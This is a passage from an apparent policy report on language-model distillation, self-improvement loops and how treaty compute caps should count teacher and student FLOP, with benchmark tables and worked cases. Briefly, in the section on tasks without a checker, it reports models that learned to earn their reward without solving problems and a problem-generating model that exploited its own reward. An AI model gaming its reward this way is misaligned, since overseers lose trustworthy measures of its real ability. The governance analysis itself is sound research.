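| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.8 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 64% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.5 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 57% |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 67.5 | 68.0 | 82.7 | 3% |
| Multi-IF (following instructions over several turns, 8 languages) | 63.2 | 31.3 | 67.7 | Student worse than chat model |

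The chat model had its own post-training, which helps it follow instructions, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison. But the differences between the rows are large. The student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME 2024 but was 20 points behind on AIME 2025, a contest held after R1's release. This may be because students do worse on problems unlike those in their training data, although the 2025 questions may just have been harder for them.

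The INCLUDE result suggests that hardly any of R1's regional knowledge reached the student. The 14-billion-parameter student compared even less well with the chat model of its size, scoring 59.7 against 63.5. Such limited transfer is plausible, because worked solutions teach methods that apply to many problems, while the student can learn a fact only if it appears in the training text. A small model can also store fewer facts.

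On-policy distillation is especially weak here, because it does little for tokens that the student almost never writes. When Thinking Machines Lab built an assistant for its company documents, it had to train the model on the documents first, then used distillation to restore the model's ability to follow instructions.

In the best-known sceptical study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often liked the students' answers as much as ChatGPT's own, but in tests of particular skills, the students improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover. Thinking Machines Lab still cites the study to warn that a student can learn the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

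Later work changed the conditions behind that result. Distillers now train students on reasoning traces instead of bare answers. They concentrate on mathematics and programming, where they can check the teacher's answers automatically and discard the wrong ones, and they measure success with exams, where a confident style does not help. The INCLUDE scores suggest that the finding about knowledge still holds, even though the broader claim that imitation transfers little real skill does not.

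It is doubtful whether distillation works well for long tasks. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, students learned best when the researchers limited their answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. When the teacher took over a student's answer after 1,000 tokens, it was 37 percentage points more likely than the student to reach the right result. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, its advantage was only 2 points, so it could provide little useful guidance by then. The researchers doubt that the method will extend smoothly to agents, which work through many steps and use software tools.

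Students can at least learn to call tools correctly. On BFCL, a test of this skill, Qwen3-8B scored 68.1, close to the 70.3 of Qwen3-32B, one of the two models used to teach the smaller Qwen3 models. R1 scored 56.9 on the same test, and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 53.5, below the 62.8 of the ordinary Qwen chat model. A distiller who wants an agent therefore needs a teacher that is a good agent. These scores don't measure whether a student can keep working on a project for hours.

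### The student's own base model

DeepSeek gave all its students the same 800,000 samples, and they turned out very differently:

| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |

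Size explains much of the difference, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better at mathematics than a Qwen student less than half its size. Both had the same teacher and data, so the likely reason is what the models had learned in pre-training. A later DeepSeek student, which Thinking Machines Lab mentions, also suggests that pre-training matters. It was built on the newer Qwen3-8B and taught by an updated R1, and it scored 86% on AIME 2024, but this improvement may be due as much to the better teacher as to the better base model.

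Most of the compute also went into pre-training. If the 8-billion-parameter model saw all 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's pre-training dataset, its pre-training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two stages that Thinking Machines Lab added took 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP of student compute, about one 3,700th as much. The distillation needed so little compute because Alibaba had already pre-trained the model, in a run that would itself exceed MIRI's limit. Epoch AI likewise says that the high return per FLOP of reasoning training in general depends on a strong pre-trained model.

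How much distillation weakens a cap on training compute depends on whether it adds abilities or brings out ones the base model already had. The *s1* result supports the second view, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics but could show a model how to use what it knows, for instance by working in steps and checking the result. If that is all distillation does, a cap on pre-training would still limit how capable students can become.

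*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives evidence for the first view. It gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems each model solved at least once. If training only brings out existing abilities, the base model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. The paper found that reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do. But the 7-billion-parameter student of R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts both had, so it seems to have learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. That student learned from 800,000 samples, 800 times as many as the *s1* student, so each view may be right for the amount of data it is based on.

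A distiller can sometimes start from a base model trained within the limit. Qwen3-4B, another student of the larger Qwen3 models, has about 4 billion parameters. Pre-training it on the full 36 trillion tokens would take about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's limit of 10^24. That leaves about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for post-training, far more than any of the distillation runs above needed. By the same calculation, pre-training its two possible teachers took about 5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the limit.

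| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B (teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated pre-training compute | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.6 | 72.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.9 | 68.4 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 61.8 | 73.7 |

The student used about an eighth of the teacher's compute and came within 8 points of it in mathematics and about 12 points in science and regional knowledge. A model whose own training fits under a limit of 10^24 FLOP can therefore get fairly close to a teacher that exceeds it, though these scores don't show how much of the student's ability came from distillation rather than its long pre-training.

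The table below compares the main post-training results. The compute figure for DeepSeek's student is a rough estimate, scaled up from Thinking Machines Lab's figure by model size and number of samples.

| Experiment | Student | Teacher | Added student compute | AIME 2024 result | What remained missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 72.6%, against 47.0% with reinforcement learning | 20 points behind R1 on AIME 2025; almost none of its lead in regional knowledge |
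| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Qwen3, 8 billion, already fine-tuned on teacher text | A larger Qwen3 model | At most 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, if on H100s | From 55.0% to 74.4% | 7 points behind Qwen3-32B |
| *s1* | Qwen chat model, 32 billion | A Gemini reasoning model | At most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP | From about 19% to 50% | 23 points behind DeepSeek's student of the same size |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3 base model, 8 billion, after 400,000 prompts | Qwen3-8B | 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP | From 60% to 70% | 6 points behind the teacher's score in Qwen's tests |

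## Can a student become more capable than its teacher?

Student models have outscored their teachers on some mathematics tests, usually by a few points, when their training included more than imitating the teacher. It is much less certain that a developer can repeat such a gain many times. Most published attempts with language models stalled within about six rounds, although a similar process once took a Go program from random play to far above the best human players.

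The answer decides whether distillation under a compute cap can advance the frontier, or only spread capability that already exists.

### Adding a signal that the teacher lacks

A student that matched its teacher's probabilities perfectly would also have the same error rate. To do better, the student needs information that the teacher's ordinary answers don't contain, such as which answers are correct.

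The method in *Dr. OPD* (2026) is a form of on-policy distillation that checks whether the student's answers are right and uses the result to decide which of the teacher's signals the student should follow more closely. After this training, a student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 35.0 in mathematics, more than its 4-billion-parameter teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation left a substantial gap between the two.

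*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter student trained with another modified form of on-policy distillation averaged 76.1% on six tests, against 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. With the ordinary method, the same student averaged 65.7%. But the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Pre-training it would take less compute than pre-training the student on the same amount of text, so this result doesn't show that a small training run can produce a more capable model than a large one.

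A developer can also distil first and then switch to reinforcement learning, so that the student no longer trains to match the teacher's answers. *EvoCoT* (2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. The student's average score in mathematics rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds, and a third round added nothing. The student improved on its distilled starting point but remained far from surpassing R1.

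### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in five. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. A distiller with a reliable checker can train the student only on the right attempts. The student may then solve such problems on its first attempt far more often than the teacher does.

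However, the checker can only choose among the teacher's answers, so a problem that the teacher never solves adds nothing to the training data. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested whether a model that trains on its own checked answers can get past this limit. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, received two before-and-after examples of a change to a text and had to write a short program that made the same change to other texts. An interpreter ran each program to check whether it worked, and the model then trained on the programs that did.

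On the easier tasks, the share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round of training and 2.3 in the second. On the harder tasks, it rose by 3.2 and 3.9. But when Strozzi allowed 64 attempts, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs. Training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. Strozzi calls this amplification rather than compounding.

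The experiment used one small model and a few rounds. Strozzi also discusses a contrary result, ProRL, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning over thousands of steps solved problems that the original model failed on every attempt. ProRL's longer training and more varied tasks may explain the difference.

Amplification can still matter a great deal for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

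### Spending more inference on each answer

Without a checker, a distiller can have the teacher answer each question many times and keep the most common answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the teacher is right 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least 8 out of 15 are right is:

Σ C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), for k from 8 to 15, ≈ 0.79

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of 15. The teacher uses 15 times as much inference compute to get from 60% to 79%. A student that learned to give the majority's answer directly would be right 79% of the time with the compute for one attempt. With 101 attempts, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

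This calculation assumes that the teacher has the same 60% chance on every question. A real model finds some questions easy and has a fixed misconception about others, so its errors on a given question tend to repeat. The next table keeps the average at 60% but spreads it unevenly over two equally large groups of questions:

| Chance of a right answer, first half of the questions | Second half | Average for one answer | Majority of 15 |
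|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 53% |

Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. In the third row the two effects cancel out, and in the last row voting over 15 answers does worse than taking one. A student trained on the majority answers would learn the wrong ones too, and would give them more consistently than its teacher does.

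### Combining several teachers

Different teachers might make different mistakes, which would make their errors more independent. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on transcripts of chess games sometimes played better than every player in the data. This depended on running the model at a low temperature, so that it nearly always chose the move with the highest predicted probability. That works much like a vote among the players, in which one player's blunder is outweighed by the better move that most of the others would make.

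Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill denoising and describe two other ways a model can outperform the sources of its training data. In skill selection, the sources are good at different things and the model follows the right one for each question. A student trained on one teacher that excels at chemistry and another that excels at law could beat both on an exam covering both subjects. In skill generalisation, the model combines what it learned from several sources to do something that none of them could. Abreu and colleagues studied all three with simulated experts and found that diverse data helped.

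A student that relied on skill selection would be broader than any frozen model but no better in any subject than the best teacher in that subject. Denoising may also work less well with language models than with chess players, because language models probably share many errors. Developers train them on much the same internet text, and often on each other's outputs.

### AlphaGo Zero and the repeated loop

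A distiller who has made a better student can use it as the next teacher. This is called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using more inference to get better answers from a model, and distillation means training a model to give those answers directly. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the version that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed for AI safety, in which a person works with several copies of a model and the next model learns from what they achieve together.

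The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its neural network looked at a board and estimated which moves were promising and who would win. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes each round as follows:

1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. For each move, a search program explored possible continuations and called the network thousands of times.
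2. Further training brought the network's first guesses closer to the moves that the search had chosen, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual results.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next round.

AlphaGo Zero's first network had no training in Go. After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It plateaued after 40 days, 29 million games and, by Ord's calculation, about 1,160 rounds.

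AlphaGo Zero's final Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best humans. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should win about 10 games out of 11. Without search, the final network rated only 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Distillation had therefore made the network highly skilled, but the program was superhuman only when it also used inference compute to search before each move.

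Go suits this loop unusually well. The rules determine the winner of every game with certainty, the program can generate unlimited new positions, and its opponent improves as fast as it does.

### Ord's argument about language models

In early 2025, the Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers might build the same loop for language models. A developer would have a model such as GPT-4o reason at length before answering, train a new model to give the resulting answers without the long reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. Ord thinks this could be a form of recursive self-improvement, and each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run.

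One round of distillation could in theory improve a model a lot. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, though the gains level off after a few factors of ten. A student that kept all the benefit of 100 times as much inference would perform like a model with roughly 10 to 100 times its pre-training compute. A language model might keep only part of that benefit, as the Go network did with search.

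A cap on student compute could still leave room for many rounds. Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy distillation run used 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP of student compute, so 1,160 rounds of that size would use about 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft sets for post-training. The teacher could use far more compute to produce the improved answers, but that is inference compute.

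Ord is unsure that the loop would work. It might plateau quickly, need a larger model at each step, take too many rounds or require years of engineering. In the October 2025 version of his argument, he added that nobody had yet seen a lab use the method successfully for language models, which he considers a reason for doubt.

However, outsiders may not be able to tell. In a comment quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was valuable mainly as a source of training data for its successor, o3. When o1 reaches a right answer, the developer can cut out the failed attempts and train the next model on what remains. Ord also notes that reasoning models outperform their base models in mathematics and science even with their reasoning switched off, so some of the ability ends up in the weights, at least after one round.

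The most direct reply is Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), which he wrote during a MIRI fellowship but which presents only his own views. It compares public test results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. By these figures, 14 times as much inference made up for a tenfold difference in training compute, although the post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. The gains from more inference also levelled off for models from every period he studied.

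Ruiloba Portilla concludes that this weakens Ord's separate argument that people could run a small model for longer to match a much larger one. He thinks the distillation loop remains a challenge, because each round could turn the extra inference into a better starting point for the next. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on one broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, which makes it much cheaper to generate reasoning traces. He can't tell from his data whether any lab has closed the loop.

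Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's related claim that reasoning models will stay expensive to run. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, partly because of distillation. But it warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, each generation in a loop could look better on tests than it is in use, and pass its weaknesses on to the next.

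### How many rounds the gains last

Researchers have since run many small versions of the loop. *EvoCoT* had models write their own reasoning for mathematics problems with known answers. *Better, Faster* (2026) used medical exam questions, and *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite and improve formal proofs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained search agents on questions that another model invented. *RemoteZero* (2026) worked on geospatial reasoning without human labels, and *MM-Zero* (2026) worked on models that handle images and text. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports on tasks whose answers an interpreter can check.

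| Loop | Model | Rounds before gains stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoCoT* | Student of R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2 | 63.6 to 66.7, then no change |
| *EvoCoT* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | Slight gain, then decline to 19.3 by round 3 |
| *Better, Faster* | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Still gaining after 5 | Smaller gain each round; two older methods rose, then fell |
| *ImProver 2* | Proof-rewriting model | 2 or 3 | Later rounds flat or worse |
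| *Dr. Zero* | Search agents, 3 and 7 billion | About 2 | Rapid early peak, then results varied with model size |
| *RemoteZero* | Geospatial model | About 6 | 63.2% to 71.3%, almost flat by the end |
| *MM-Zero* | Image and text model, 8 billion | Still gaining after 5 | 50.7% to 54.1% in visual mathematics after 3 rounds |
| *The Frontier Must Grow*, earlier series | Four parallel lines of models | Varied from 1 upwards | Only one line improved at every step |

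In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why such loops first accelerate and then stall. A better model solves more problems, so more of its answers pass the check and the next round has more training data. Eventually it solves nearly all the problems within its reach, and further rounds teach it little. They also prove that, under certain conditions, moving from easy problems to harder ones works better than training on a fixed mixture of the two.

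This suggests that some loops stalled for lack of new problems. *RemoteZero* tested the idea by doubling its pool of training data at each step, and attributes the earlier plateau mainly to using a fixed pool. In its main experiment, *The Frontier Must Grow* had a 4-billion-parameter model set itself new tasks while an interpreter supplied the correct answers, and the model's accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) improves the teacher along with the student. The teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, writes new problems for every round.

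These experiments mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ran for a handful of rounds. They show that a small-scale loop soon stops producing gains, but they can't rule out that a large developer with better models and a steady supply of checkable problems could achieve much larger gains.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

A self-training loop can make a model worse if nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, both the model and the majority answers improved. With longer training, the model learned to earn the reward without solving the problems, and its performance suddenly collapsed. The survey also cites a finding that repeatedly pre-training on a model's own unfiltered text does not improve realistic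 language models. The gains that others report depend on prompts and filters that people designed.

Repeated training on model output can also make a model narrower, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose one text in 1,000 deals with some rare subject, and each model trains on 1,000 texts written by the previous one. The first batch has a 37% chance of containing nothing on that subject. In that case, the next model has no examples to learn from, and later models can't recover what is missing.

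Test scores may hide this loss for a while. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work in which models answered more questions correctly on the first attempt but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. It also cites a team that traced the plateau in long self-play runs to the model that invents the problems, which had learned to exploit its own reward.

Ord suggests that developers could extend the loop to essays by generating many, editing them repeatedly and keeping the best. But a model would have to judge which essays are best, and its blind spots would shape the training data. He also says the loop might work only in areas such as mathematics and programming, producing superhuman ability there without broadly improving the model. Even that would worry MIRI, because much of AI research is programming, and a developer can automatically check whether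 training code runs and how low a model's loss falls.

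## Whose compute should count towards the limit?

If the limit of 10^24 FLOP counts only the compute used to train the student model, a developer can distil during either pre-training or fine-tuning and stay under it. Counting the teacher's inference compute as well puts distillation during pre-training over the limit, but makes little difference to the total for fine-tuning. To cover fine-tuning too, a rule has to take account of the teacher's own training. It can add the teacher's training compute to the student's total or, more simply, depend on whether the teacher's training exceeded the limit.

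### Two worked cases

Two invented cases show how much depends on the counting rule. Both use the same teacher, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. If it was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds a fifth of that, the proportion Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The teacher's training then totals about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

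In Case A, a distiller fine-tunes an existing model with 32 billion parameters in one pass over 800,000 of the teacher's answers, each 5,000 tokens long. The answers total 4 billion tokens, so training the student takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP and generating the answers takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

In case B, a distiller pre-trains a new student with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the teacher scores every token. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the scoring takes 1.1 × 10^24.

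| What counts | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Student compute only | 7.7 × 10^20 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| Student compute and teacher inference compute | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^24 (over) |
| Both, plus 10% of teacher training compute | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 (over) |
| Both, plus all teacher training compute | 4.0 × 10^24 (over) | 6.0 × 10^24 (over) |

The 10% share is arbitrary. Case A would go over the limit at a share of about 25%.

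Case A leaves out the pre-training of the existing model. If that model was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that adds this to the total puts Case A over the limit before the teacher generates any text. It would also put any other fine-tuning of that model over the limit, with or without a teacher. A treaty that allows such models to be fine-tuned has to exclude the base model's pre-training or set a separate limit for post-training, as MIRI's draft does at 10^23 FLOP. Case A's student compute is less than a hundredth of that separate limit.

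The result also depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. Their outright prohibitions start at 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, neither case would exceed it under any of the four counting rules, even with Case A's base model included. If the teacher had used ten times the training compute, both cases would again exceed the limit under full counting.

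### What teacher inference adds

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) splits the compute used in distillation into teacher inference and student training, and describes the student's part as relatively small, which is true only if the teacher is much larger than the student. Training takes three times as many FLOP per parameter as inference, so teacher inference uses more compute than student training only if the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters. Teacher inference makes up 28% of the combined total in Case A and 55% in Case B.

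*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* counts a token each time the student trains on it, so three passes over the answers in Case A would triple the student's compute and leave the teacher's unchanged. For mixture-of-experts teachers, the paper counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and counting all of them would raise the compute for scoring in Case B from 1.1 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

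A distiller may also throw away most of what the teacher generates. Erben and colleagues point out that one training example might be the best of 10 attempts or of 100, and that someone would have to decide whether the rejected attempts count. In Case A the decision hardly matters, because even if they all count, the teacher would have to generate about 3,400 answers for each one the distiller keeps before the total reached 10^24 FLOP. The decision matters more in the self-improvement loop that Ord describes, which relies on heavy inference.

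Real projects can fall between the two cases. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme example.

A weakness of counting inference is that the distiller may not have to run the teacher. In Case A, someone else might already have published the 800,000 answers. Erben and colleagues argue that a rule should not treat a company that generates synthetic data itself differently from one that acquires it elsewhere. They would therefore leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could also train other models, and count a teacher's inference only when its output is tied to the student being trained. They give distillation with the teacher's probabilities as an example. Their approach gives a total of 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP for Case A and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for Case B.

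However, their test for deciding what counts does not fit Case B well. Under the test, a computation counts if it directly updates the student's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the student's current state. A teacher with fixed parameters does neither when it scores a fixed text, and a distiller can store the scores and train several students on them. The test suits on-policy distillation better, because the teacher then scores what the student has just written. If a treaty copied the test word for word, a distiller could call the stored scores a dataset and bring the compute counted in Case B back down to 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

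Regulators have little experience with these questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute-threshold regime imposes an obligation on inference, although Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute.

### Counting all or part of the teacher's training

The case for counting the teacher's training compute is that most of what the student gains comes from that training. Counting all of it would also stop a developer from repeating distillation indefinitely, provided that each student's total is carried over to the next student. If every round uses 10^22 FLOP, the hundredth student has a total of 10^24 FLOP. If only the student's own compute counts, the hundredth student has a total of 10^22 FLOP, the same as the first.

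A treaty would need rules for counting compute when models share some of their training. Suppose a student learns from two teachers that share a base model but had separate reinforcement learning, and that each teacher took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, like the teacher in the cases. Adding their totals gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the shared pre-training once, as Erben and colleagues recommend for models that developers merge, gives about 4.7 × 10^24. For models built out of existing ones, they suggest counting only the largest single total, which would give 4 × 10^24. They concede that a developer could hide compute under this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

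Teacher and student can also train at the same time, a method called codistillation. According to Epoch AI, Meta used it for Llama 4 Maverick, whose teacher was the larger Behemoth. The teacher may then keep training after the student has finished learning from it, and the treaty would have to specify whether that later training counts.

Full counting treats the student as if it had absorbed everything the teacher learned, although some of it is always lost, as *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) stresses. Adding a share of the teacher's compute seems fairer, but there is no agreed way to work out the share. Four plausible methods give very different results for Case A:

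| How to set the share | Share | Teacher training compute added |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's part of the tokens in the fine-tuning run | 100% | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Teacher's part of all the tokens the student ever trained on | 0.03% | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Case A's part of everything the teacher writes, if that is 10 trillion tokens | 0.04% | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Equal split among 1,000 students | 0.1% | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |

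Better measurement would not settle which of these is right. Erben and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to say how much the compute spent on a helper model improves the data it produces. Even if an experiment showed how much a teacher had raised a student's test scores, they see no reliable way to convert that improvement into FLOP. Any share a treaty used would have to be set by convention, and every distiller would have reason to argue for a smaller one.

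### What researchers recommend

Pistillo and Villalobos avoid adding up the teacher's FLOP by either testing whether the teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the two proposals give different results for Case A. The teacher is over the limit, so checking the teacher's compute covers the student. Lowering the limit to 10^23 FLOP does not cover the student, because its fine-tuning used only 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The factor of ten is also a rough summary of very different results. Pistillo and Villalobos cite distilled models that matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, and one that took 50 times less compute than its teacher. In Case A, the teacher's training took about 5,200 times as much compute as the student's fine-tuning. If the base model's pre-training counts too, the ratio falls to 1.4.

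Another of their recommendations would work against them here. To spare ordinary users, they would ignore fine-tuning below 15% of the compute that went into the original model. They derive this from a scaling law for pre-training, in which the extra compute needed to lower the loss by 2% is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

They regard 2% as about the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. For Case A's base model, the floor would be about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 560 times the student compute. But DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which Case A resembles, improved greatly after a roughly similar run. The formula describes what a model gains from additional ordinary text, and a capable teacher's answers can improve a model far more per FLOP. The floor would therefore have to exclude distillation.

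Erben and colleagues suggest something similar. They would let developers leave minor operations out of their detailed accounts if those operations together make up less than 20% of total training compute, though a regulator could still ask for details if a technique seemed risky. Case A's distillation, teacher and student together, comes to about 0.04% of the total when the base model is included.

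Casper and colleagues propose exempting open and free resources. Under that exemption, Case A stays under the limit if the teacher is open-weight, but exceeds it if the teacher is closed and equally capable. Open-weight teachers, which the exemption covers, are also the easiest to use and the hardest to withdraw.

Epoch AI, writing with policy staff from Google DeepMind, proposes no formula for combining student and teacher compute, and doubts that better counting would be enough. Methods such as distillation, synthetic data and reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning) interact in ways nobody understands well. A FLOP used for one can also add much more capability than a FLOP used for another. Epoch AI recommends research into better metrics, direct evaluation of models, and rules for particular applications or whole organisations.

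The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out how AI companies recommend measuring training compute, takes the narrowest approach. It does not discuss distillation, but it excludes discarded versions of a model from the count because no information from them explicitly enters the final one. A teacher model should not qualify, since the student learns from it, but a developer who never released the teacher might claim the exclusion.

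At least one regulator, the European Commission, includes the original model's compute when it decides whether a distilled variant counts as a general-purpose model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The next table applies the proposals to the two cases with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, leaving out Case A's base model:

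| Proposal | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos: cover every student of a teacher above the limit | Covered | Covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: divide the limit by ten for distilled models | Not covered | Covered |
| Casper and colleagues: count the teacher unless it is open and free | Covered only if the teacher is closed | Covered if the teacher is closed, or if the distiller's own use of an open teacher counts |
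| Erben and colleagues: count the teacher's scoring but not reusable text | Not covered | Covered |

Much of the disagreement comes from different aims. Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues want to identify models that deserve a closer look, not prohibit them. Case A is the cheaper and more common way to distil, so a treaty that covers only Case B would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### One teacher with thousands of students

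Full counting adds the same training run to every student's total. If 1,000 developers each distil the teacher from the two cases, their totals add up to more than 4 × 10^27 FLOP, although training the teacher took only 4 × 10^24. A teacher could plausibly have that many students. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

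The teacher's full compute should count towards each student's total, because a cap applies to each model separately and the thousandth student can be as capable as the first. Counting the same compute repeatedly would be a mistake in an estimate of how much compute the world has used, but a cap has a different purpose. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be worse, because the most widely copied teacher would then add the least to each total, and the first student's total would keep falling as others appeared.

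Paperwork is a more practical concern. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers who make several variants of one base model should report only the best of them every six months. That could work for a law that requires reports or tests, but under a prohibition every variant has to be legal, so developers would still need to check each one. The check would be quick if developers only had to establish whether the teacher was above the limit, because the answer is the same for all its students.

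### Web text that already contains model output

People post a lot of AI-written text online, and developers collect it with the rest of their training data. If any large model whose text ended up in that data counted as a teacher, and all of its training compute were added to the new model's total, almost every new language model could be over the limit.

Setting a minimum number of tokens of teacher text would not separate the two situations. If just 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token web collection came from large models, that would be 15 billion tokens, nearly four times what the student in Case A learns from. A minimum percentage would cover Case A, where all the fine-tuning text comes from the teacher, but the distiller could bring the figure down to 20% by adding 16 billion tokens of human writing, which would take only 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

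A knowledge requirement addresses the difference more directly, because the rule would apply only if the developer knew, or should have known, that the text came from a particular model above the limit. Someone who sends 800,000 prompts to a teacher knows this, while someone who collects web pages usually doesn't. The weak point is the market for training data, where a vendor could sell the teacher's answers without saying where they came from. Erben and colleagues warn that it is hard to find synthetic text in a dataset, let alone work out which model wrote it. Requiring developers to ask vendors for the source would help, as long as vendors could face penalties for lying.

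A minimum quantity is still useful alongside a knowledge requirement, to exclude trivial use. If the minimum were 100 million tokens, Case A would exceed it by a factor of 40. A set of 1,000 reasoning traces like the one in *s1* would be exempt, since it would come to about 5 million tokens at Case A's answer length. That exemption seems tolerable if so few examples mostly bring out abilities the base model already had.

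### Teachers whose compute is secret

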